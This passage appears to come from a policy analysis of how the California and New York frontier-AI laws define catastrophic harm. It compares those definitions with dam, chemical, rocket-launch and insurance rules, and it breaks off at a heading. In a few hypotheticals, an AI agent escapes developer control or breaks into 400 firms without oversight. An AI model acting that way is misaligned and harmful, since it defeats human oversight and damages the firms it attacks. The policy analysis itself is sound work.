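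HSE, writing four years later, accepts that FN-curves have drawbacks but calls them a helpful tool "in the absence of much else". Its rule about a single industrial activity and the Dutch practice of assessing transport per kilometre also make it harder to choose a convenient boundary. This helps in practice, but the logical problem remains, because two neighbouring plants could still get a different verdict after a merger that made neither of them more dangerous. A better reply to the criticism is that expected disutility needs weights that nobody has agreed on. HSE makes this point about comparing the death of a child with that of an older person, or an ordinary death with one from a dreaded disease. Average harm also depends heavily on the worst cases if the size of disasters follows a power law, as it might for AI.

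The objection matters most when a regulator uses a line to define acceptable risk, and much less when crossing the line only brings closer scrutiny, as in South Holland. In that case, an inconsistent verdict creates some extra work at most.

The square rule is also hard to apply to harm with no obvious upper limit. Suppose a risk follows a power law with an exponent of 1 and exactly meets the Dutch value at 10 deaths. At 100 deaths it is 10 times too high, and at 1,000 it is 100 times too high. Unless something caps the harm, whether the risk passes depends on the largest disaster the assessor considers.

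### Assuming that the dam fails

HSE says that where a hazard is very uncertain, a precautionary approach may mean focusing more on consequences than on likelihood. US dam regulators do this routinely. Federal guidelines sort dams into low, significant and high hazard potential. A dam has high hazard potential if its failure or misoperation would probably kill at least one person. It has significant hazard potential if deaths are unlikely but the flood could do serious economic or environmental damage or cut off essential services.

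The class depends on the harm a breach would cause, not on how likely the dam is to fail. Engineers assume a breach, model where the water would go and look for people in its path. A dam above a town has high hazard potential even if it is new and in perfect condition, and a crumbling dam may have low hazard potential if it is above empty pasture. The class helps decide how often inspectors visit, how large a flood the dam must withstand and whether the owner needs an emergency plan, though the details vary from state to state. If a builder puts houses in the valley, the dam can move up a class even if the dam itself has not changed.

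This approach prevents an owner from escaping the duties by giving an optimistic estimate of the probability of failure. It can also be wasteful, because an owner who has already made failure extremely unlikely stays in the same class. The threshold of one death is tolerable partly because a high hazard classification requires more care but does not forbid the dam.

Dutch planning has moved in the same direction. According to LPVL, the government found that FN-curves did not match how officials and residents think about danger. The main tool under the 2024 act is the "attention area", a zone around a hazardous activity where an accident could kill people even indoors. An explosion area covers places where the blast pressure could exceed 10 kilopascals, and the area for toxic clouds extends up to 1.5 kilometres. New hospitals and primary schools inside fire and explosion areas must meet extra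 building requirements. Probability is still used, but only to screen out extremely unlikely accidents. In the 2020 plans, mapmakers could ignore accidents less likely than 1 in a billion a year, and officials were still debating whether to raise that cutoff to 1 in 100 million.

The map includes no count of victims. Omgevingsweb describes what remains of group risk as a duty to think, weigh and justify. In *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes*, den Breejen (2025) reports that authorities still often consider group risk when deciding whether new buildings near transport routes need extra protection, and he questions the value of doing so.

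### Counting tonnes instead of deaths

The Seveso III Directive applies to a site once it holds a listed quantity of a dangerous substance. Most substances have two thresholds, such as 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, or 50 and 200 tonnes for ammonia. Above the lower threshold, the operator must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. Above the upper threshold, the operator must also prepare an emergency plan and a safety report describing possible accidents and either their probability or the conditions under which they could occur. Every operator must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, and the authorities must close a site whose measures are seriously deficient.

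An operator can't avoid the stricter duties by spreading its stock across substances with similar hazards. It divides the amount of each substance by its higher listed quantity and adds the results, and the stricter duties apply if the total is 1 or more. A site with 15 tonnes of chlorine and 100 tonnes of ammonia is below both quantities, but its total is 15/25 plus 100/200, or 1.1.

An inspector can tell whether these duties apply by checking the tanks, without forecasting any deaths. The same European Union law uses numbers for deaths, injuries and damage in euros only after an accident, to decide whether a member state must report it.

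California also starts with proxies, since a model's training computation and a company's revenue determine who has the heaviest duties. It then uses the severity figure to decide which risks those companies must manage. Seveso has no such second step, so the operator of a large chlorine store must guard against a leak that could kill three people as well as one that could kill 300. A legislature could likewise remove the threshold of 50 from an AI developer's planning duty and keep it for reports. Planning would then cost more, because a general-purpose model can contribute to small harms in far more ways than a chlorine tank can, and developers might give less attention to the worst risks. Listing particular kinds of behaviour, as the AI statutes already do, would limit that cost.

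A regulator can set a proxy without estimating harm. In 2001 HSE said that missing data often made it hard to link a worker's exposure to a chemical with a probability of illness. Where it could find no safe level and the possible effects were serious, HSE normally set a maximum that was reasonably practicable for the workplaces where exposure was hardest to control. Workers' exposure then had to be as far below that maximum as was reasonably practicable. The limit reflected what good equipment could achieve, which companies could measure even while doctors were unsure about the danger.

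### Rocket launches: from expected casualties to insurance

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, uses forecasts both to prevent accidents and to arrange payment for them. Its safety rules, as adopted in 2020, cap expected casualties (deaths and serious injuries) among the general public at 0.0001 per launch. A rocket with a 1 in 50 chance of failing and an average of 0.004 casualties per failure has 0.00008 expected casualties, so it meets the cap.

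A cap on expected casualties would also allow a 1 in a million chance of harming 100 people. The FAA therefore added a check that assumes failure, much as dam engineers do. If a reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties once it had happened, the operator generally needs a way to stop the rocket in flight or other adequate protection. The figure for the rocket in the example is 0.004, so it would need such protection even though it meets the main cap.

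In the U.S. Code's *Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, Congress requires a launch company's insurance to cover the "maximum probable loss" from claims by third parties and the government, but leaves the amounts to the Secretary of Transportation. The FAA's regulations, in eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, define the maximum probable loss as the greatest loss that anyone could reasonably expect. A loss counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million for third parties, or at least 1 in 100,000 for government property and personnel.

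Suppose a launch has a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing third parties more than $10 million, a 1 in 10 million chance of costing them more than $80 million and a 1 in a billion chance of costing them more than $1 billion. The FAA fixes the probability at 1 in 10 million, so the maximum probable loss is about $80 million and the company buys that much insurance. The AI statutes fix the dollar amount instead.

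The FAA also calculates the maximum probable loss itself, normally within 90 days of receiving the information listed in eCFR's *Information Requirements for Obtaining a Maximum Probable Loss Determination*. It revises the figure if new facts emerge before the launch activities end. The required insurance can't exceed $500 million for third-party claims or $100 million for government property, or the most the world market offers at a reasonable cost, if that is less. Federal law provides for the government to pay third-party claims above the company's insurance, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars.

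Copying this for AI would require knowing how fast the probability falls as losses grow. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing more than $1 billion of damage, and larger losses follow a power law, the loss with a 1 in 10 million chance of being exceeded is $100 billion for an exponent of 2 and $10 trillion for an exponent of 1. A rocket carries a known amount of fuel over a known route, which limits how far its loss estimates can diverge. For AI, the sum would probably depend mostly on the insurance market's capacity rather than on the probability.

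### Does frontier AI have the data?

Regulators need accident rates to apply a limit that pairs severity with frequency. If a type of accident has never happened in n years of operation, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n a year. To show from experience alone that a rate is below HSE's 1 in 5,000 a year, a regulator would need about 15,000 years of operation without such an accident. The EU's roughly 12,000 Seveso sites accumulate that many site-years in 15 months. If 50 frontier models had each been in use for two years without a catastrophe, regulators could only rule out a rate above about 1 in 33 a year. Even that assumes the next model will behave like earlier ones, but developers build each new model to do things earlier ones couldn't.

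Chemical and aircraft engineers have too few disasters to measure their frequency directly, so they estimate it by combining the failure rates of parts. Researchers can do something similar by estimating how often a model gets through each stage of a cyberattack. But attackers, unlike mechanical parts, respond to stronger defences by looking for another way in. Aviation regulators haven't solved the problem of estimating failure rates for ordinary software either. In their guidance, they don't accept a calculated error rate for a program, and instead call for more rigorous development and testing the worse a failure would be. An AI regulator could do the same without knowing p.

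For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the launch rules require the estimate to take account of earlier rockets developed and launched in similar circumstances. Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 could provide a comparable starting point for estimating how often models get out of their developers' control. But they provide no data on how often loss of control leads to 51 casualties, because it hasn't done so.

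To assign a consequence class, assessors need a way to estimate whom a failure would harm. For a dam, engineers need the volume of water, the shape of the valley and the location of the houses. A similar analysis might be possible for an AI model that runs the machinery at one plant, using the plant's own accident studies. For a general-purpose model that might help someone make a pathogen, or might itself spread through the internet, assessors have no comparable way to trace the harm. If they assume that the safeguards fail, the most capable models could all end up in the top class, and a regulator could no longer use the classes to decide which of them needs the most attention.

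Proxy thresholds need the least data. Developers can record how much computation they used to train a model, and evaluators can test whether it completes a simulated attack. But regulators lack good evidence of how either measure relates to harm. Twenty-five tonnes of chlorine will be as poisonous in ten years as they are now, whereas developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation. Capability thresholds avoid that problem but depend on tests revealing what a model can do.

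## Do the rules for counting deaths, injuries and damage still work for a predicted event?

People who argue about what to count after an event can consult hospital records and repair bills, but a forecaster has to apply the same rules to an incident that has no date, victims or bills yet. An inflation adjustment works just as well in advance, and a detailed definition of serious injury works nearly as well. The rule for deciding which losses belong to a single incident is the hardest to apply in advance.

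### One incident or several?

On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew two airliners into the twin towers of the World Trade Center, 17 minutes apart. That summer the developer Larry Silverstein had insured the site with about two dozen insurers, for a total of about $3.5 billion "per occurrence". Everyone agreed that the loss far exceeded that amount. He could therefore recover up to $3.5 billion if the attacks were one occurrence and up to $7 billion if they were two, according to the court opinion in *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire* (2003), available on vLex.

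Only one insurer had issued a final policy by then. The others had issued binders, which are short temporary contracts. The binders did not define "occurrence", so juries had to work out what Silverstein and each insurer had meant by it, according to a later opinion, *SR Intern. Business Ins. v. World Trade Center* (2006, vLex).

The first trial was about whether a form written by Silverstein's broker bound the 13 insurers that provided most of the cover (Insurance Journal, 2004). The form grouped all losses from "one cause or one series of similar causes", however far apart they were in time or place (PropertyCasualty360, *Was WTC Loss Just One Occurrence?*, 2002). In May 2004, after more than two weeks of deliberation, the jury found in favour of Swiss Re (Simpson Thacher, Swiss Re's lawyers, *Second Circuit Affirms Trial Court in World Trade Center Suit*, 2006). That December, a second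 jury found that there had been two events in a trial involving nine insurers that had not used the form (JURIST, *World Trade Center leaseholder wins jury verdict in insurance battle*, 2004).

An appeal court upheld both verdicts in 2006, finding no contradiction because the insurers had agreed to different terms, Claims Journal reported. Swiss Re had a 25% share of the cover, so the difference between one occurrence and two was up to $875 million for that company alone. Silverstein became entitled to about $4.6 billion in all. The last seven insurers settled in 2007, after more than five years of litigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WTC insurers to pay $2 billion*.

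The broker had designed the form to help policyholders by grouping related losses, according to Mondaq's *911 an occurrence that changed the world*. Grouping helps a policyholder who would otherwise pay a separate deductible for each loss, but it hurts one whose losses exceed the limit, as Silverstein's did. Under the AI statutes, the developer always benefits from splitting losses into separate incidents, because a smaller incident is less likely to reach the threshold.

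#### How courts group losses

English courts use a more general test, which compares the losses by cause, time, place and the intentions of the people responsible, and asks whether an informed observer would see one event. In *Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance Company Ltd v Heraldglen Ltd & Ors*, the judge Field (2013) upheld arbitrators who had used this test and found that the attacks on the towers were two events. There had been two hijackings, and the towers "did not stand or fall together". The arbitrators accepted that both attacks were part of a single plan, but held that a plan is not itself an event.

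Two earlier cases discussed in the judgment had the opposite result. In 1970, hijackers blew up three aircraft within minutes of each other at a desert airstrip, and the arbitrator counted the losses as one event. In 1990, Iraqi forces captured Kuwait's airport and took 15 of Kuwait Airways' aircraft. They flew the last one out weeks after most of the others, but the judge decided that the airline had lost all 15 in one occurrence, on the day of the invasion.

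These decisions rest on facts that emerged later. The arbitrators in the Twin Towers case relied on the findings of the official commission on the attacks, and the test uses what observers now know, even if nobody understood it at the time. Even with that evidence, juries and arbitrators applying different wording reached different answers about how many events there were. A forecaster has to decide how many there will be without knowing how the attack will unfold.

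#### Hours clauses

Reinsurers often avoid some of this argument with an hours clause, which limits an event to a fixed number of consecutive hours, usually 72 or 168, according to the Singapore Reinsurers' Association's *Hours Clause*. One contract wording in Law Insider's *Common use of Loss Occurrence Clause in Contracts* also limits an event to one US state or Canadian province and its neighbours. The insurer can often choose when the hours start, but no earlier than its first recorded loss, according to another wording from Law Insider. It can therefore wait for the claims to arrive and then choose the period with the largest losses.

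A forecaster can't apply an hours clause without simulating when every loss occurs. Verisk's *Modeling Fundamental Accounting for the Hours Clause* describes how hard this is even for storms. The model has to calculate the loss at each location in each hour of every simulated event, and insurers have no standard way to assign a claim to an hour. After the European storms Lothar and Martin, some reinsurers also agreed to treat the storms as separate events although the clause would have combined them.

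A clause can set a precise time limit and still leave unclear which kinds of loss it covers. Insurance Journal reported that one of the World Trade Center's insurers had a 72-hour clause for natural disasters and for "vandalism and malicious mischief", and that the two sides argued over whether that phrase included terrorism.

Another option is to define events by physical cause. In 2001 a reinsurer proposed wording that would count one earthquake, or one instance of high water, as one event, and would use hours only if nobody could determine the number of events that way (Business Insurance, *Reinsurer seeks more precise event definition*, 2001). Events defined this way are easier to forecast, because earthquake models already take a single earthquake as their starting point.

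#### A cyberattack that lasts five weeks

Suppose an AI agent acting without human oversight damages the systems of 400 firms over five weeks. Property damage totals $1.25 billion, but no more than $400 million of it occurs in any seven-day period. The worst-hit firm loses $20 million.

| How the losses are grouped | Largest incident | More than $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| One cause, or a series of similar causes | $1.25 billion | Yes |
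| Any 168 consecutive hours | $400 million | No |
| Each firm separately | $20 million | No |

The English test could give either answer, depending on how the agent got in. If it slipped malicious code into one software update that all 400 firms installed on the same day, the case looks like that of the Kuwaiti aircraft, which the airline lost together although they left at different times. If it broke into the firms one by one with the same technique, the case looks more like that of the Twin Towers. A Californian court could consider these insurance cases but would not have to follow them.

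Grouping the one-by-one attacks would be difficult because the legislature dropped the broader wording of the July 2025 draft and kept only "a single incident".

For planning, it makes more sense to group losses by a shared cause that somebody could have removed. If the developer could have stopped all 400 break-ins by shutting down one agent, it should consider them together when deciding how strong its safeguards need to be. How quickly the damage spread matters much less for that decision.

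"Cause" can be read too broadly. In a British case about a negligent underwriter, Lord Mustill said that a cause could be a continuing state of affairs or even the absence of something happening, according to Locke Lord's *World Trade Center*. The bad contracts were still separate events, although they all came from the underwriter's negligence. If a forecaster treated the release of a model as the cause, everything the model ever did would be one incident and the word "single" would exclude nothing. A legislature could avoid this by grouping only the losses from one continuous operation or one compromised system.

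Grouping also means the forecaster has to estimate how losses are related. Suppose each of the 400 firms has a 1% chance a year of an attack that costs it about $3.1 million. The expected loss is $12.5 million a year whether or not the attacks are connected. If they are independent, about four firms are attacked in a typical year, and the chance of losing $1 billion is practically zero. If all the firms are attacked together through one shared flaw, there is a 1% chance a year of losing $1.25 billion. Investigators can find out after an attack whether the firms shared a flaw, but a forecaster has to make an assumption about it, and the estimated chance of a $1 billion loss depends on that assumption.

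### What is a serious injury?

US regulators give air accident investigators a detailed definition of serious injury. According to eCFR's *§ 830.2 Definitions*, an injury qualifies if it does any of the following:

- requires more than 48 hours in hospital, starting within seven days of the injury;
- breaks a bone, except for simple fractures of fingers, toes or the nose;
- causes severe bleeding or damage to nerves, muscles or tendons;
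- involves an internal organ;
- involves second- or third-degree burns, or burns on more than 5% of the body.

An investigator can apply most of this from medical records. SB 53 has no such list and doesn't define the three terms it uses, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025): "serious injury" in the definition of catastrophic risk, "bodily injury" in two of the incident rules and "serious physical injury" in the 24-hour reporting rule. The different wording suggests that bodily injury is a lower threshold than the other two. It is less clear whether "serious injury" includes lasting psychological harm, which "serious physical injury" presumably does not.

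Suppose a nerve agent kills 12 people, puts 20 on ventilators for a week and keeps another 300 in hospital for 30 hours. Under the aviation rule's hospital test, the total would be 32 dead or seriously injured. Under the Seveso notification rule, which uses a stay of 24 hours, it would be 332. The aviation total might rise if an investigator decided that the milder cases involved nerve damage or an internal organ.

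In this example, the choice of definition changes the count by a factor of ten, so it matters more than California's decision to lower the threshold from 100 to 50. Two developers could forecast the same attack but disagree about whether it was above the threshold because they used different definitions.

Parts of the aviation rule suit plane crashes better than the harms that AI developers worry about. A person who catches an engineered virus may not fall ill within the rule's seven-day limit. The international version of the definition, reproduced in *Serious Injury*, also covers verified exposure to infectious substances or injurious radiation. That fixes the delay problem but could greatly inflate the count. If 10,000 people inhaled a pathogen and 30 became seriously ill, all 10,000 might count once tests confirmed their exposure.

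The aviation rule counts a death as a fatal injury only if it happens within 30 days of the accident. One railway rule used 24 hours, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 7-2 Fatality Definition/Reporting by Mode (as of July 2014)* (2015). Such limits let officials close their records, which a forecaster doesn't need to do. A radiological weapon might cause most of its deaths through cancers decades later, and a developer would have little reason to leave those deaths out of a plan. SB 53 sets no time limit, which is sensible for planning but makes it hard to know when an actual count is final.

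A good definition of serious injury can work both for counting past injuries and for assessing future risks. A federal rule on public transport, reproduced by FindLaw, uses nearly the same list of injuries alongside duties to identify hazards and assess risks in advance. US regulators have set one national definition for serious injuries in road crashes, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *The National Definition For Serious Injuries MMUCC 4th Edition*. California could adopt such a definition for AI without changing the threshold of 50, and would only have to adapt the list to disease and poisoning.

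### Does interrupted business count as property damage?

Insurers and accountants usually treat damaged property and lost business as different kinds of loss. If a fire destroys a bakery's oven, the oven is damaged property, and the sales the bakery misses while it waits for a new one are lost income.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion. The outage did not involve a frontier model, but it is a useful test of how to measure damage. Technicians could usually repair a computer by restarting it and deleting a file, and most of the loss came from interrupted business.

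The three state AI laws use the words "damage to, or loss of, property", and define property as tangible or intangible. Intangible property clearly includes data and money in a bank account, which a cyberattack can destroy or take. It could also include a company's goodwill, which California law treats as something a person can own. But an airline doesn't own the fares it expects to collect next week. On an ordinary reading, most of the CrowdStrike loss would not count, and the $5.4 billion outage might well fall below the $1 billion threshold.

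SB 53 could be read more broadly. A computer that doesn't work is worth nothing to its owner while the fault lasts, so the owner has arguably lost its use. A court might measure that loss by the income the computer would have helped to earn. The legislature told courts to interpret SB 53 liberally, which supports this reading. But if the legislature had wanted to cover all economic loss, it could easily have said so. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered damage to "rights in money or property", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. This might have included an airline's right to payment for tickets it had already sold, though probably not sales it had yet to make. The amended Act no longer uses the phrase.

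After an outage, companies can sort their losses into categories and argue over the borderline ones in court. Forecasts often start with a single total. The cybercrime estimates discussed earlier, for example, combine stolen money, repairs and disruption. Suppose a developer forecasts an attack that would cost $5 billion, of which $300 million is destroyed data and equipment. The forecast is above the $1 billion threshold if the law counts all of the losses, but below it on the narrow reading, which counts only the $300 million. On that reading, a cyberattack that mostly interrupts business could be one of the costliest harms an AI model causes and still require no plan, unless it also threatened more than 50 people.

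The exclusion for lost equity value is easier to apply. CrowdStrike's shares lost roughly a third of their value within a few weeks of the outage. Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, so counting the fall as well as the lawsuits and lost customers behind it would count some losses twice. The exclusion also means that forecasters don't have to predict the stock market. But it covers only equity, so if an attack on a bank halved the price of its bonds, the bondholders could argue that they had lost intangible property.

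It is also unclear whether stealing model weights causes a loss of property. The weights are valuable intangible property, but a thief who copies them deprives the developer only of their exclusive use. If that counts as a loss of property, the theft of one leading model could pass $1 billion without any attack on anybody else. Under the part of California's SB 53 that protects employees, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident if it causes property damage, but under the main reporting rule it must cause death or bodily injury.

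### Contributing to harm and adding to risk

Courts often deal with harm that has several causes. In 1956 the House of Lords ruled for a foundry worker whose lungs were damaged by dust from two kinds of machine, only one of which his employer had failed to control properly. The dust from that source had made a material contribution to the damage, meaning more than a negligible one, and that was enough. The California Supreme Court took a similar approach to asbestos in 1997, allowing a claimant with cancer to succeed by showing that a company's product was a substantial factor in the total dose, and so in the risk of the disease. In both cases the claimant was already ill, so the court could ask where the dust had come from.

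If a man has released nerve gas in a station, investigators might use chat logs to see what he asked an AI model and what it answered. They can also test whether he could have made the gas without the model's help. A developer assessing the model before release has no such evidence, and has to estimate how many people would try such an attack, how many of them would use the model, and how many of those would have succeeded without it.

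This estimate can produce two quite different numbers. Suppose the yearly chance of a nerve gas attack that harms more than 50 people is 10 in 10,000 without the model and 12 in 10,000 with it. In half of the cases with the model, the attacker gets expert help from it.

- The chance of an attack to which the model contributes is 6 in 10,000 a year.
- The chance that the model adds is 2 in 10,000 a year.

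Four of the six attacks carried out with the model's help would have happened without it. If a court had to decide whether a particular attack would probably have failed without the model, the developer would win on these statistics alone. Under a material contribution rule, the developer could lose because the model did help.

The wording of SB 53 fits the first number better, since the law covers the risk that a developer's activity will "materially contribute" to the harm. Risk analysts usually prefer the second number, because it shows how much safer the public would be without the model. It is also a better guide to how much a safeguard is worth. But if two companies' models would each give an attacker the same help, removing either one changes nothing, so by the second number neither developer adds any risk. Each could then justify releasing its model by pointing to the other's. The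 statute partly avoids this, because a developer can't excuse dangerous information by pointing out that another foundation model also provides it.

"Materially contribute" can therefore work in a forecast, though it is more useful for identifying which scenarios a developer should examine than for measuring the harm the developer could prevent. Ideally, a developer would estimate both numbers and say which one it used.

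#### Pointing to somebody else

The amended RAISE Act has a provision on causation that SB 53 lacks, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out. Under the text published by the New York State Legislature, nothing in the Act prevents a large developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for alleged harm.

This makes sense after an event. The developer could blame the attacker, a customer who turned off a safeguard or a hospital with no backup generator, and a court could weigh the evidence. The provision doesn't guarantee that the argument will succeed. The argument may not come up often under the Act itself, because the Act penalizes failures such as missing reports, and victims can't sue under it.

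The provision is better read as preserving a defence, with no effect on which risks a framework must cover. When a person uses a model to build a weapon, someone other than the developer is always partly responsible. If that removed the risk from the definition, a developer would never have to plan for misuse, even though expert help with weapons is the first behaviour on the statutory list. A developer in California can presumably make the same arguments without such a provision.

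New York's earlier bill had stricter causal conditions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the developer's conduct had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the harm had to be a probable consequence of that conduct, and there had to be no reasonable way to have prevented it. Requiring a "probable" consequence can make a liability test a poor fit for prevention. After a disaster, a judge can decide whether such conduct tends to produce that sort of result. Beforehand, a massacre with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening is well worth preventing, even though it is not probable in any ordinary sense.

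### What will $1 billion mean in ten years?

Gas pipeline operators in the US must report an accident that causes enough property damage, even if it hurts nobody. For decades the threshold stayed at $50,000, so inflation gradually brought smaller accidents within the rule. In 2021 the US pipeline regulator raised it to $122,000 and adopted a formula that adjusts it each year for consumer prices.

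The AI statutes set a fixed damage threshold of $1 billion. If prices rise by 3% a year, that sum will be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years. An incident that would do $800 million of damage now falls below the threshold, but the same damage would cost about $1.08 billion in ten years and would exceed it.

Inflation, like the choice between 50 and 100 casualties, usually makes little difference to a forecast. If inflation reduces the real value of a $1 billion threshold to $744 million, the probability of passing it rises by about a third under the power law used earlier, with an exponent of 1. That increase is much smaller than the likely error in a developer's estimate.

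A forecaster needs to know which year's prices to use. If a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, people may still be running copies in 2036. The natural reading is that damage in 2036 counts in 2036 dollars, so for a long-lived model, inflation slowly lowers the threshold in real terms. Adjusting the threshold for inflation each year would remove the problem, and it works the same way for predicted damage as for actual damage.

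Nobody in California has to propose a change to the $1 billion figure, because the Department of Technology's annual review covers only which models and companies the law regulates. AGORA's text lists what the department must consider, including whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it and whether outsiders can verify this. The department could still mention the figure, and the legislature could change it at any time, but neither has a deadline for reviewing it.

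New York's review is broader. From 2028, an office in the Department of Financial Services must publish a yearly report that includes any updates it recommends to the Act, which could cover the thresholds for casualties and damage. The two states' figures might then come to differ, since only New York's officials would have a regular occasion to reconsider theirs.

### Does a threshold of 50 people match one of $1 billion?

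When US agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they put a money value on reducing the risk of death, called the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million, the total they would pay to prevent one expected death. It suits a prevention rule better than a compensation rule because it concerns small risks to people nobody can yet identify, not the worth of any particular person's life.

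The Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life for 2024 was $13.7 million. The department values a severe injury at 26.6% of that amount and a serious injury at 10.5%, using its own grades of injury rather than the aviation definition. At those rates, the smallest incidents that pass the casualty threshold are valued as follows.

| 51 people with | Value |
|---|---|
| Fatal injuries | $699 million |
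| Severe injuries | $186 million |
| Serious injuries | $73 million |

For deaths, the casualty and damage thresholds match fairly well. At the value of a statistical life, $1 billion corresponds to about 73 deaths, and the difference between 73 and the casualty threshold of 51 is small compared with the uncertainty in any forecast. If the value of a statistical life rose with prices at 3% a year and the $1 billion stayed fixed, the two thresholds would be equal after about 12 years. Nothing suggests that legislators chose the figures to match, especially since California halved the casualty figure and kept the $1 billion unchanged.

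For injuries, the match is poor. An incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody passes the threshold, at a value of $73 million, while one that destroys $990 million of property doesn't. The department's values already reflect how much people would pay to avoid injury, so a legislator who defended this difference by saying that people matter more than property would have to argue that the law should give injuries much more weight than those values do. The gap would be wider if courts adopted the aviation definition of serious injury, which includes many broken bones that the department would grade as moderate and value at 4.7% of a death.

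The statutes also keep the two totals separate. An attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property passes neither threshold, although the deaths and damage together are valued at about $1.45 billion. Killing 51 people without destroying any property would pass, even though the total value is less than half as much. The Seveso Directive addresses a similar problem at sites that store several chemicals by adding up the fraction of its threshold that each chemical reaches. Under a rule like that, 40 deaths would be 80% of the casualty threshold and $900 million would be 90% of the damage threshold, so the attack would count because the sum, 170%, is above 100%. A court could calculate this from the final totals after an attack, but a forecaster would have to estimate how often deaths and damage occur together, since an attack on a power grid might cause both and a theft of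 cryptocurrency only financial loss.

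## Who judges that a threshold is crossed, and how do people behave near it?

After a disaster, the person who decides whether the harm passed a threshold usually has records of the loss and doesn't personally pay for it. Under the AI statutes, the developer makes the first judgement about its own product without such records, and pays for any precautions.

### Checking the developer's estimate

Frontier AI developers, or evaluators they hire, are largely responsible for verifying that their models are safe, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). The state laws add some checks, which catch different kinds of mistake.

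| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published summaries of assessments | A kind of attack that the developer left out | Optimistic assumptions in calculations that outsiders can't see |
| Ban on false statements | A public claim that the company's own documents contradict | A low estimate that staff made in good faith |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | A worrying result that a manager suppressed | A danger that nobody in the company noticed |
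| Outside evaluators, if the developer uses any | Abilities that the company's own tests didn't find | Risks that the evaluators had no time or access to test |
| Independent audits, in Illinois from 2028 | A company that doesn't follow its own framework | A framework with weak limits |

None of these checks shows directly whether a probability is right. If a developer estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year when it is really 1 in 1,000, there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without the catastrophe that would expose the mistake.

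Regulators could learn more by asking developers to forecast frequent events, such as how many users will get past a safeguard in the three months after a release. A developer that regularly underestimates them is probably also too optimistic about rare events, although the two kinds of forecast can go wrong for different reasons.

A state could also make the estimate itself, as the Federal Aviation Administration does when it calculates how much insurance a rocket launch needs. Officials have no product to sell, but they would need to understand a model nearly as well as its developers do.

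### Could liability do the job instead?

If a company had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would have a reason to take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented, and no official would need to check its estimates. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that help determine whether liability works better than regulating safety in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

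A developer with $20 billion available to pay claims, including its insurance, could pay in full for a cyberattack that does $1.1 billion of damage but for only a tenth of one that does $200 billion. Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full damages they owe "judgment proof", and Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that this can happen to firms as well as individuals. If the larger attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, preventing it would save the public an average of $200 million a year but save the developer only $20 million. If a safeguard that prevented it cost $50 million a year, the developer would have no financial reason to buy it, even though it would save the public four times its cost.

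Smaller companies reach this point much sooner. The smallest developers that SB 53 counts as large might be unable to pay for $1 billion of harm. This gives the damage threshold some rationale for them, though nothing suggests that legislators had it in mind. The rationale is weaker for a company that could pay many times as much.

A developer may be more likely to escape a lawsuit over the smaller attack. If $1.1 billion of damage is spread over hundreds of firms, each sees only its own break-in, and perhaps nobody will trace them all to one model. If victims had a 40% chance of tracing the attack and winning, the developer would treat it as a $440 million loss. Governments would investigate $200 billion of damage much more thoroughly. Even then, an engineered virus might carry no sign of which model helped its maker, and a statute can shield a developer from claims.

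Developers usually know more than officials about how their models work, which favours liability because developers can then choose their own precautions. Their knowledge advantage is probably larger for harm just above $1 billion, since developers and insurers can learn from many smaller cyberattacks. They have much less to learn from when the possible damage is $200 billion, and the government may know more about who would attempt such an attack.

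Liability costs little to run until something goes wrong, whereas a regulator needs staff every year. If supervising the developer cost $50 million a year, that would be far more than the expected annual loss from the smaller attack ($1.1 million) but only a quarter of the expected annual loss from the larger one.

For harm just above $1 billion, there is a reasonable case for relying mainly on liability if the developer is rich and victims can identify it. The case for regulation is much stronger for harm far above that. This fits Shavell's conclusion that liability should mainly control the typical accident, while significant hazards to health or the environment also need direct constraints. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows that neither approach alone reduces risk by the right amount. Regulators know too little about the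 risk, and companies discount harm they may never have to pay for, so using both is often better.

Donald Wittman's *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* (1977) treats the choice between regulation and liability as a choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring outcomes. Police can fine drivers for speeding, or courts can make them pay after a crash, and the better choice depends partly on which is cheaper to observe. AI catastrophes are too rare for anyone to learn much from outcomes, which leaves inputs such as safeguards and security to monitor. But the AI statutes mostly cover whether a developer has written and followed a plan, not how good its safeguards are.

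*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson, 1990) gives another reason to combine liability with regulation. Companies can't be sure how much care a court will demand, so under negligence rules alone some may take too little and others too much. A safety standard can set a minimum, and legislators can set it lower than they would if regulation were the only control, because liability still applies above it. This could justify SB 53's light duties for harm that a developer could afford to pay for. The argument is much weaker for a $200 billion disaster, because the threat of liability stops growing once the harm exceeds the company's assets.

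### Staying just below the line

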